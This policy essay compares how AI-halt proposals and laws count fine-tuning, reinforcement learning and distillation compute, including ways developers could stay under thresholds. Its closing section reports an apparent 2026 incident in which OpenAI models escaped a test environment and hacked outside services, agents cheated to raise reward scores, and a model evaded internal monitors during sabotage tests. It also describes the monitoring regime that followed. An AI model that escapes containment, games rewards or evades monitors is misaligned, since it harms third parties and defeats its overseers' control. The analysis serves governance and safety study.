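The draft treats reinforcement learning as training, and producing rollouts is part of reinforcement learning, so the natural reading is that rollouts count towards the cap. But generating text changes no weights, so a developer could argue that only the updates optimise the model. If a developer generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, generation takes 20 FLOP per weight and the update takes 6, so counting only the updates would miss more than three-quarters of the computation.

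Even with a clear rule, rollouts would be hard to detect. The draft's monitoring depends on telling training apart from inference (running a model without changing it). One proposed method is to connect chips with slow cables, since training needs much more traffic between chips than inference does. But generating rollouts is inference, so a developer could do it on chips that inspectors have cleared for serving customers and send only the results to the training cluster. Cursor has already generated rollouts on spare customer-serving chips for commercial reasons.

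Generating training data with another model is even further from the draft's definition of training. Suppose an existing model with 32 billion active parameters writes 520 billion tokens of worked solutions, and a developer fine-tunes a second model on them. Writing the solutions takes about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a third of the cap. If the developer generates ten answers to each problem and keeps the best, the total rises to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than three times the cap. The draft does not count this compute toward the second model's total, and it allows inference on existing models. The same gap would exclude the compute used to train separate specialist models, such as DeepSeek's, when a developer combines them.

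A developer could use even more compute, up to 10²⁴ FLOP, to train a completely new network on an old model's outputs, because the new network's weights have had no earlier training. This would not matter much if the new network only imitated one old model, since the developer already has that model, but it would matter more if the network combined the skills of several.

### What inspectors could refuse

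For runs above 10²² FLOP, the draft covers many of these gaps by giving officials wide discretion. The developer must hand over the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give supervised access to all the data. Inspectors from the United States and China, both present at the site, must then consent in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes, and the draft sets no criteria for these decisions. An inspector could reject a tenth instalment just because of the previous nine, or insist on counting generated data.

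Even after a run is approved, the coalition's technical body can ask for copies of the model as it trains, and can order a pause if it finds worrying capabilities. The order can apply to a whole class of runs, so one alarming result from reinforcement learning on code could stop all training of that kind. The technical body can also test finished models and examine their training data for signs of dangerous aims, such as automating AI research.

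This discretion would let each country block the other's harmless medical or industrial runs for commercial advantage, and a developer would have no published standard to appeal to. The discretion also does nothing about runs below 10²² FLOP, where the draft is weakest.

Runs that need approval may use only techniques on an approved list. MIRI would fill the list with methods from before the agreement, so a new method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. For domain fine-tuning, the list would block new algorithms but allow heavier use of old ones. Reinforcement learning on software tests, teacher models that grade each token, and hints inserted into coding sessions are already public and would presumably qualify.

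New data is harder to freeze because a hospital's worked cases or a coding company's user sessions are not obviously a "technique", even if they make the training far more effective. The draft's definitions do count data curation and data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, so the technical body could approve particular ways of producing data, but it would still have to judge each new dataset separately.

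The draft's research rules can be hard to apply when a training method might transfer to other domains. The draft restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose systems, but permits research on applications such as medical diagnosis if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Suppose a team finds a better way to reward diagnostic reasoning. The draft permits the research if the method works only on diagnosis, but may prohibit it if the method also improves a model's reasoning in chemistry and law. The team might not know which is true until it has run the experiment.

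### How the text changed

An earlier version, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same three limits and, in its *Article II*, the same definitions of a training run and of post-training. It has no memory limit for small clusters, but the main differences are in who approves a run and what research remains legal.

Under the website's *Article IV*, an international agency reviews each proposed run, and the run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the period. The later draft requires active consent from both countries. The website's *Article VIII* restricts any improvement to frontier training methods that raises capability or efficiency, with no exemption for medical or other applied research. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide from 2026, keeps the later draft's approach but leaves out the list of techniques.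 The guide omits a lot of detail for brevity, so the missing list probably doesn't reflect a change of policy.

| | Book website | Scher and colleagues | MIRI's 2026 guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above 10²² FLOP | agency; 30 days' silence is consent | written consent of US and Chinese inspectors | consent of US and Chinese inspectors |
| List of approved techniques | none | yes | not mentioned |
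| Who grants carve-outs | agency, after a two-thirds vote of the governing council | technical body; any council member can veto | technical body |
| Applied research, such as medical diagnosis | no exemption | permitted if it doesn't advance general ability | permitted for narrow applications |

The later draft restricts individual training runs more and applied research less. This suits a developer who wants to use existing methods in a new field, provided the run is small or both governments agree to it.

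### How far the medical carve-out reaches

The draft lets the technical body create carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. A carve-out can permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP with oversight, and can create a presumption that inspectors will approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

The paragraph on carve-outs doesn't mention the 10²³ FLOP cap on post-training, but the more natural reading is that a carve-out can lift that cap as well. The draft defines post-training as a kind of training run, and it would be odd if the technical body could authorise 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a medical project but not 5 × 10²³. A strict reader might still conclude that the cap applies to a medical run on an existing model.

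On that reading, the exception could be very large. With 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train Kimi K2.5 on 5.2 trillion tokens, about a third as many as Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. The draft sets no upper limit for an authorised run. It also doesn't require the finished model to be useful only in medicine, or anyone to test it in other fields. Such tests would be useful because Qwen also improved in general science after NAVER trained it on medicine.

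Several other provisions would restrict a carve-out. The technical body doesn't have to grant one, and either the United States or China can veto it. The list of approved techniques makes no exception for medicine. Officials could also compare copies of the model on general tests during the run and order a pause if its scores in law or programming rose sharply, though the draft doesn't require them to.

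Scher and colleagues describe carve-outs as a way to allow safe, application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars. Carve-outs make good sense for a system that learns only to drive, but much less for a general model that can already write software. MIRI's 2026 guide refers to "narrow safety or medical purposes", but training a general model for a narrow purpose can still have broader effects. Drafters could reserve the large exceptions for new single-purpose models and keep general models under the 10²³ cap, whatever field they are trained in.

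### Too low now, or too high later

Some critics think the limits are too strict. The European Union's extra duties start at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which the draft bans a training run outright, and models trained with far more compute than either threshold have not caused a catastrophe. One critic calculated that 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025, and proposed allowing unmonitored clusters of around 64 chips. The drafters, however, want to keep small clusters from reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, because they expect that amount of compute to produce much more capable models by the time an agreement takes effect.

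A more serious objection, made by some people who support strong controls, is that a broad halt would slow the safety research that could eventually end it. They argue that researchers need more capable models, both to study and to use as assistants. The draft's exemptions cover safety evaluations but not the training of better models for safety research. Supporters of the draft reply that a research team could ask the coalition for more compute and justify the request. That may work for a few large projects, but it would be slow for the many small experiments that researchers run to learn what is worth scaling up.

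This objection applies mainly to new models. For existing ones, 10²³ FLOP leaves plenty of room for further training to correct a safety fault.

The opposite criticism is that the limits will soon be too high, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less compute. An older estimate, based mostly on pretraining, is that the compute needed falls threefold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, estimates a 16- to 60-fold fall each year. If these rates applied to coding models, the compute needed to match Composer 2 would drop below the cap after nearly five years at the threefold rate, just under two years at the 16-fold rate, and about fifteen months at the 60-fold rate.

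Those dates are very rough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds a fast decline, by a factor of several each year and possibly ten or more, but warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift estimates by almost a factor of ten. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought a 16- to 26-fold fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was plausible, but said this overstated underlying progress. The figures also describe whole models in a period of unrestricted research, and progress in post-training under a halt could be much slower.

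How much the draft's research restrictions would slow progress depends on where the savings come from. Epoch AI suggests that most of them may come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, the restrictions would slow progress less than intended, because a developer could keep improving its training data, such as coding tasks or medical cases, while using only approved techniques.

The draft allows for falling compute needs. The technical body can test models from approved runs to see what a given amount of training now achieves. Its director can lower a limit immediately for thirty days when delay would be a security risk. After that, the lower limit needs the governing council's agreement. Enforcing a lower limit would be harder than setting it. One critic thinks 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence, an amount that 16 H100s could perform in under two hours.

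MIRI's own researchers take the problem seriously. *The Closing Window*, by one of the draft's authors, concludes that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the team's workshop papers, one simulation found that a developer could also pass 10²⁶ FLOP by linking small clusters, using under $4 billion of hardware spread across sites too small to require monitoring. Another of the papers examines more than 20 ways to verify research restrictions, including automated reviews of training code that involve a human only when something looks suspicious.

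Open weights make the timing of a lower cap more urgent for post-training than for new models. *The Closing Window* counts a model as dangerous if somebody could modify it into one that causes catastrophic harm. If 10²³ FLOP became enough to modify a published model in this way, lowering the cap would come too late to contain it, because anyone could already have the weights. If the model were small enough to fit in memory, 16 chips could do the modification in about ten weeks.

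## How other halt proposals and existing laws count fine-tuning

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, compares eight proposals, of which only MIRI's has a separate cap on further training. Three others limit total training compute, and the remaining four focus on checking compliance and don't specify a limit. Other proposals and laws may require a licence for further training, count it towards a total, or not mention it.

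### The six-month pause

The last group includes the best-known call for a halt, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". The letter was published in the same month as GPT-4, and more than 31,000 people have signed it.

The letter does not mention fine-tuning, so whether the pause covered it depends on what "more powerful" means. If it means more capable, a company that trained GPT-4 further until it was clearly better at maths would have broken the pause. But *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which the institute published nine days later, describes a pause on models "larger than GPT-4" and suggests applying it to training runs above a compute threshold. Fine-tuning normally leaves a network the same size, and at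 the time it used little compute. Under either limit, developers could have kept fine-tuning GPT-4.

The signatories evidently wanted some of this work to continue, since they asked developers to concentrate on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". Much of that involves fine-tuning, and a more accurate model is usually more capable too. The institute also stressed that the pause would cover only frontier runs by the largest developers, not AI research in general.

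In early 2023 the omission probably seemed minor. It would have mattered much more in a similar mid-2024 pause on models larger than GPT-4o. If OpenAI started from GPT-4o to make o1, as outside analysts believe, it could have built o1 without breaking that pause.

### A treaty limit on each system

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes much stricter rules, under which states would prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹.

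This draft does not mention fine-tuning either. It limits the compute required to develop a system, which most naturally includes later training. On that reading, a developer with a model pretrained on 8 × 10²³ FLOP could add another 2 × 10²³. However, the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs, so a developer might argue that only the latest one counts.

How fine-tuning is counted would hardly matter for frontier models, because the ban on possession would make the base models illegal. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 are both over the limit, so nobody could lawfully keep either one or train it on medicine. But governments could not recall the published weights, and anyone who illegally kept a copy of Kimi might see little reason not to fine-tune it too.

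The draft separately prohibits human-level AI, regardless of the compute used, so fine-tuning a small model to that level would be illegal. The draft also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers now do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Read literally, the definition would not count that training. Miotti can't have intended this, but a treaty would need a rule for converting between precisions.

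### Counting everything behind a model

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives the most thorough accounting. It proposes a hard limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute behind any AI output, and a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on how fast a system runs. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

To find the total computation, an auditor starts from an output and works backwards through every computation that could have changed it. For a fine-tuned model, this includes the original training, the fine-tuning, and any computation used to prepare the fine-tuning data. For a distilled model, it also includes training the teacher model.

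Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then trains it on answers from an unrelated teacher model that took 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The student's total is 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, plus the compute used to write the answers and train on them. That leaves less than 10²⁶ FLOP for reinforcement learning. If only the student's own training counted, the developer would have nearly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP left.

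This closes the gap in the MIRI draft that lets a developer benefit from compute spent on other models without counting it. It would also count the compute used to train the specialist models that DeepSeek later combined. Discarded rollouts would presumably count too, since the score a program gives each attempt affects how the weights change.

There are two exceptions. Whole models that are tried and then rejected do not count, so a developer could run many fine-tuning experiments and count only the one it kept. The compute used to produce an input also does not count once a human has made a "significant change" to that input. If doctors substantially rewrote a teacher model's medical answers, the teacher's compute might drop out of the total. Without some cut-off, the rule would be hard to apply, because ordinary web text now includes a great deal of AI writing. But a developer could hire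 people to edit synthetic data mainly to keep the compute that produced it out of the total.

The limit is also high. A model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could receive 49 times that amount in further training before it reached 10²⁷. Aguirre intends the limit to prevent runaway superintelligence, not to freeze models at their current level, and he expects regulators to adjust it.

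For systems below the limit, Aguirre relies partly on liability. Developers would face the strictest liability for systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality, and lighter rules for systems that lack one of the three. This would give developers a reason to describe a fine-tuned general model as a narrow one. A coding agent built on Kimi K2.5 has a narrow purpose, but it is still general unless the training has removed the base model's other skills. A court would need test results from outside the domain to tell whether the agent is narrow or general. Aguirre also wants judges to be able to order a halt to dangerous work. Judges would need to specify in such an order whether "developing" a model includes further training of one already on sale.

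### Licences and hardware counters

According to *How to Catch a GPU*, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) requires a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, but gives no FLOP figure for them. For training, it requires a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibits runs above 10²⁷. Aguirre describes the plan as more centralised than his own, with all frontier development going through one international body.

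A rule based on effects could catch a small training run that made a model much more capable, which a compute limit would miss. But someone has to predict the effect before the run begins. When NAVER trained Qwen3.8 on medicine, for example, the model's general science score rose too, and a developer in NAVER's position might honestly not have expected that. If officials waited for test results, the more capable model would already exist before they decided whether it needed a licence.

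*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) does not discuss fine-tuning, but it describes a mechanism that would count it automatically. Each AI chip would share a sealed box with a small supervising processor, which would record how much computation went into each intermediate result and pass the figure on as a "receipt". Adding up the receipts, back to the first random weights, would give the total compute used to produce a model. The hardware would not need to distinguish pretraining from fine-tuning.

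Existing models have no receipts, so if a developer loaded Kimi K2.5 onto the new chips, the count would start at zero unless an official entered an estimate of the earlier training. The hardware is several years away.

A simpler version, offline licensing, could arrive sooner. Each chip gets a FLOP budget and, once that runs out, stops until an authority renews it. This would restrict further training as much as pretraining, though the authority could not tell from the chip alone which one it was being used for. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that developers could evade limits on individual chips or devices by splitting a large run into many small ones.

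The level of their limit is uncertain. They cite 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny, but Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a point above which training is illegal. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the team may have meant the stricter reading.

These proposals would treat Composer 2 very differently. Moonshot's training of the base model and Cursor's further training used an estimated 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

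| Proposal | Limit | Further training of an existing model | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | "more powerful than GPT-4" | not mentioned | unclear |
| Miotti's draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | not mentioned, but probably counted | illegal, as is its base model |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | needs a licence if it increases capability | needs a licence |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | counted, along with data preparation and teachers | legal, but must be reported |
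| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | not mentioned, but the proposed hardware would count it | illegal if the limit is a ban |

### Laws that count fine-tuning but don't stop it

Existing laws attach duties to large models but let training continue. Some legislators have still had to decide how to count fine-tuning, and anyone drafting a future halt could borrow their wording.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first US threshold. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted, and Pistillo and Villalobos concluded that this was unclear. The question had little practical importance at the time, since no known model had passed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

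California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set numerical thresholds for fine-tuning. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning one of these models with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Less fine-tuning would have created a "derivative" of the original model.

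This left a gap below the main threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning apparently would not have counted at all if the base model was not already covered. A developer could therefore have pretrained a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and then used as many again to fine-tune it. An earlier version of the bill might have covered such a model, because it also applied to models likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations. The final version dropped that test, which would have been harder to apply but less dependent on how a developer divided its training.

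California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original training run. The law covers models whose total exceeds 10²⁶ operations. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and all developers of covered models to report serious safety incidents to the state.

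The introductory text of the European Union's AI Act includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in the compute counted toward the Act's cumulative threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Including synthetic data matters for reinforcement learning and distillation because it means counting computation that does not itself change any weights. However, Pistillo and Villalobos note that the Act does not address the reuse of models. The compute a teacher model uses to write training examples therefore seems to count, while the compute used to train the teacher may not.

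The European Commission's guidelines set a separate test for a company that modifies another company's model. The modifier counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, explains that this threshold is an "indicative criterion", so other evidence of a significant change could also matter.

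### One model under four rules

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later spends 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning for code. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the later training uses 22 per cent as much compute as the pretraining.

- **SB 53:** the reinforcement learning takes the model over the 10²⁶ threshold, so it becomes a frontier model under the law.
- **SB 1047:** the original model was below 10²⁶, so the later training would apparently not have counted and the model would have stayed outside the bill.
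- **Executive Order 14110:** the developer would have had to report the model if fine-tuning counted, but the order left that open.
- **European Union:** the model was past 10²⁵ before the reinforcement learning began, so its developer already had the extra duties. If a different company had done the later training, it would have been below the one-third mark and would probably not have become a new provider.

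Composer 2's estimated total compute is below all three American thresholds, however one counts. But Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had, which is about nine times the EU's one-third threshold. If the estimate is right and Cursor offers the model in the EU, Cursor would probably count as the provider of a new model, and the total would be above the level for extra duties.

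The European fraction lets companies add the most training compute to the largest models. A company could add about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to Kimi K2.5 before reaching one third, but 3 × 10²⁵ to the model in the example. A fixed cap like MIRI's does the reverse. The fraction makes sense for deciding which company is responsible for a model, but as a limit in a halt, it would allow the most additional training on the models that were already the most capable.

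Splitting a modification into smaller ones is a problem here too because, as Orrick points out, the guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications are counted together. Suppose a company makes three modifications, each using 30 per cent of the compute already in the model. The model's total training compute would grow by a factor of 1.3 each time, to about 2.2 times the original, without any single modification reaching a third.

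### Four ways to stay under a threshold

Developers can also get more capability from a given amount of counted compute. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways to do this that could weaken reporting laws, and each could also weaken a halt.

The simplest way around a training threshold is heavy fine-tuning. A developer with a model just under the threshold trains it further on general data instead of pretraining a bigger one. If the law applies the threshold to each run separately, neither run exceeds it.

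Model reuse includes distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", a new model learns from trained ones but can outperform them. One kickstarted system matched a system trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps, and its final performance was 42 per cent higher. "Reincarnation" uses earlier systems to speed up the training of a new one. It took 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier system, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass it.

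A company could also train a large teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a smaller student model that stayed below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating the student whenever its teacher is over the threshold. Regulators could also lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10²⁵ in the United States and 10²⁴ in Europe. But tenfold is near the top of the range of compute savings. In one set of distillation experiments they cite, the best students saved 60 per cent of the compute, a factor of 2.5. Counting the teacher's compute, as Aguirre proposes, avoids choosing one factor for every case.

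Model expansion adds new, untrained weights to a trained network and then continues training. The larger network learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. In the studies Pistillo and Villalobos collected, expanded models needed 20 to 76 per cent less training. They suggest halving the threshold for expanded models, or cutting it to a fifth to be cautious.

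Expansion matters more for a halt than those savings imply. DeepSeek's results suggest that network size limits factual recall, and a developer might overcome that limit by enlarging an old model. A halt would therefore have to define whether an enlarged model counts as existing or new. If it counts as existing, a halt on pretraining alone could allow developers to keep building bigger networks.

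The fourth method is to use more computation when the model answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained efficiently with 10²⁴ FLOP would normally use around 10¹¹ FLOP per request. Using 100 to 1,000 times as much can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. So if the developer used 10¹⁴ FLOP per request, Pistillo and Villalobos would treat the model as if it had taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In maths and coding, using 100,000 to a million times as much computation per request can replace a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase in training compute.

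None of the three legal frameworks examined counted the computation a model uses to answer requests. This computation may be less attractive as a way around the rules, because the developer pays for it with every request, while training is a one-time cost. A training halt would not stop it, but Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* both propose limits on how fast a system may run, which would at least restrict it.

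### The 15 per cent proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos think counting every fine-tuning run would create a lot of work for little benefit. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, and most fine-tuning runs use very little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted a rule that would ignore ordinary adaptation but catch what they call "disguised model retraining".

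They proposed counting fine-tuning towards the US threshold once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, in one run or several combined. For a model near 10²⁶ FLOP, which they estimated would cost around $100 million to train, fine-tuning would count once it cost more than about $15 million. The rule would affect few small companies or university groups. Because it adds up separate runs, it also addresses the splitting problem that the European guidelines leave open.

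The 15 per cent figure comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how language models improve as pretraining grows. The measure is test loss, the size of a model's errors when it predicts text it has not seen. Pistillo and Villalobos took from the study that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. They also estimated that loss varies by about 1 per cent by chance, so a fall of about 2 per cent would be needed to be confident of a real improvement. The increase in compute that produces such a fall is:

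0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

The smallest increase in compute likely to produce a detectable improvement in prediction is 14.4 per cent, which the paper rounds up to 15. The paper treats this as the point where fine-tuning may create new general abilities, which is a much bigger claim than a detectable improvement in prediction.

One of their examples overstates the rule's reach. They write that it would subject models trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the US threshold of 10²⁶, but such a model would need another 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of fine-tuning to reach it. If fine-tuning used exactly 15 per cent of the original training compute, the original model would need to have been trained with about 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

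Even for continued pretraining, the Chinchilla data are an imperfect guide. They describe the best results for each amount of compute, which developers get by increasing the size of the network and the amount of text together. Fine-tuning usually leaves the network's size fixed, so 15 per cent more compute should reduce the loss by less than 2 per cent. If so, the rule would start counting somewhat too early.

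For reinforcement learning, the error is in the other direction and probably much larger. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at maths or programming without improving its prediction of ordinary text. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became a reasoning model through reinforcement learning that used compute equal to 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute, a quarter of the proposed threshold. Epoch AI estimates that post-training with about a hundredth of the old pretraining compute reduced the pretraining needed by a factor of ten.

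Even before reasoning models, fine-tuning with relatively little compute could sometimes improve a model substantially. Pistillo and Villalobos' chart includes Google's Minerva, which made large gains in maths with further training that used less than 10 per cent of the original compute. They also cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute. They treated such cases as exceptions, which was more reasonable when most fine-tuning taught models style and format.

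Later training has also grown. K2-Horizon's later training came close to the proposed threshold even before reinforcement learning, and Cursor's further training of Kimi exceeded it many times over. The 15 per cent rule would now cover some flagship models but still miss smaller runs that change a model substantially.

Lowering the percentage would catch more of those runs, but also many that only adjust a model's tone or fix a safety fault. Setting a better percentage would require experiments that measure how general capability, rather than prediction loss, changes as reinforcement learning increases. The curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted are a start, but a percentage that worked for maths on one model could be badly wrong for biology on another.

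## OpenAI's pause of reinforcement learning in August 2026

None of the proposed halts has taken effect, so there is little evidence of what a developer does when it has to stop some of its training. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which paused reinforcement learning for safety reasons in August 2026. A halt that covered only pretraining would have allowed that work to continue. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns. Anthropic disclosed a similar but narrower pause two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

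### From the July incident to the August statement

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service in which models run code during training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. Reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams adapted, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

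The next announcement concerned Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the July hack. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

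OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the whole slowdown. The last column of the table comes from the company's later updates.

| Work | Position on 18 August | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | two-week pause, already over | continued under stricter controls |
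| Largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | on hold | restarted on 28 August |
| Astra work below the new security standard | many workloads still paused | OpenAI released Astra on 3 September |
| Smaller training runs and evaluations | continuing | some experimental runs still held back on 1 September |

OpenAI did not say when the two-week pause took place, but the figures it published in September suggest that most of it fell between 20 July and 6 August. If so, the July hack prompted the pause, and the finding about Astra led to separate restrictions.

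The August statement named only reinforcement learning as paused. It did not mention pretraining, though OpenAI wrote of strengthening safeguards "across all stages of the training process", and its security rules covered every workload involving Astra, which could include pretraining. OpenAI may well have continued pretraining new models throughout the pause, but it has not confirmed this.

### Why OpenAI treated reinforcement learning as the risky stage

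OpenAI said it had considered frontier reinforcement learning runs among its highest-risk work because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. During reinforcement learning for agents, a model repeatedly runs code and uses software and gets better at both, whereas in pretraining it only predicts text, which has no effect outside the training run. A safety test at the start of a reinforcement learning run may also be out of date by the end, because the model has become more capable.

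Rewards are another source of risk, because a model may learn to raise its score by cheating. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic identified their reinforcement learning environments as part of the problem. Redwood Research, which reviewed the July incident for OpenAI, thought the agents were seeking a higher score and not pursuing a longer-term scheme.

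These reasons mostly concern what a model might do during training, and they would justify a pause even if OpenAI expected the training to add little capability. But chief executive Sam Altman also cited capability. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment.

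The July hack happened during an evaluation, so a rule that covered only training would not have applied to it. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki admitted that OpenAI had tools for detecting what a model intended to do but had not used them in that evaluation because it underestimated the system. 杨 reports this admission in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

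### The conditions for resuming

OpenAI cleared its research workloads one at a time. Code written by a model had to run in a more isolated environment, and riskier work had to be better cut off from the internet. OpenAI also began using its own models to continuously attack these barriers and find weaknesses.

OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

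OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored. Heath (2026) points out in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that this is not 20 per cent of all the company's internal inference. Monitoring would also take a much smaller share of the compute in a training run. On the earlier estimate, reinforcement learning takes 10 FLOP per active weight for each token, and generating text accounts for only 2 of them. Monitoring would add 20 per cent of 2, or 0.4, which raises the total by 4 per cent. The share of chip time could be higher. A post-training cap should probably exclude monitoring, since otherwise developers could train for longer by monitoring less.

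The conditions on alignment were vaguer. OpenAI said it needed more evidence that its models behaved as intended before it started the largest run, and that smaller runs would help provide that evidence. It published no score that a model had to reach, and did not say what result would have kept the run on hold.

### Where the computing power went

The July shutdown affected a service that many training runs shared, whereas the August restrictions applied specifically to Astra. Researchers largely worked around the August restrictions by training other models. In the week after 7 August, GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent, according to OpenAI. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

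Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed. For every 100 GPUs, the change was roughly:

- Astra-class models: from 25.5 to 10.4
- other models: from 74.5 to 87.3
- total: from 100 to 97.7

Total reinforcement learning compute fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI concluded that when new controls arrive, compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". This supports the earlier assumption that a pretraining-only halt would move chips to reinforcement learning. However, the figures cover only one week at one company and don't show how much the other models improved.

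### The largest run goes ahead

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it was on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the run was for future versions of Astra and that the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. In August the company had called the run "planned", so it is unclear whether it had begun before the hold.

By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. For example, the model had built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved much better than its predecessor. In tests based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure 56 per cent of the time when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. These results are useful evidence about the model OpenAI was about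 to release, but weaker evidence about how later versions would behave after a much larger training run.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after it first raised the possibility of Critical capability. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen safeguards, but the hold on the largest run affected later models. The Rundown AI's *Pacing comes to the AI frontier* quotes Altman as saying in August that the slowdown "impacts further out releases".

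OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal misconduct in it. When testers told it to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. This weakens the case for resuming, because monitoring was one of the main conditions. OpenAI said that the findings came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

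### Anthropic's narrower pause

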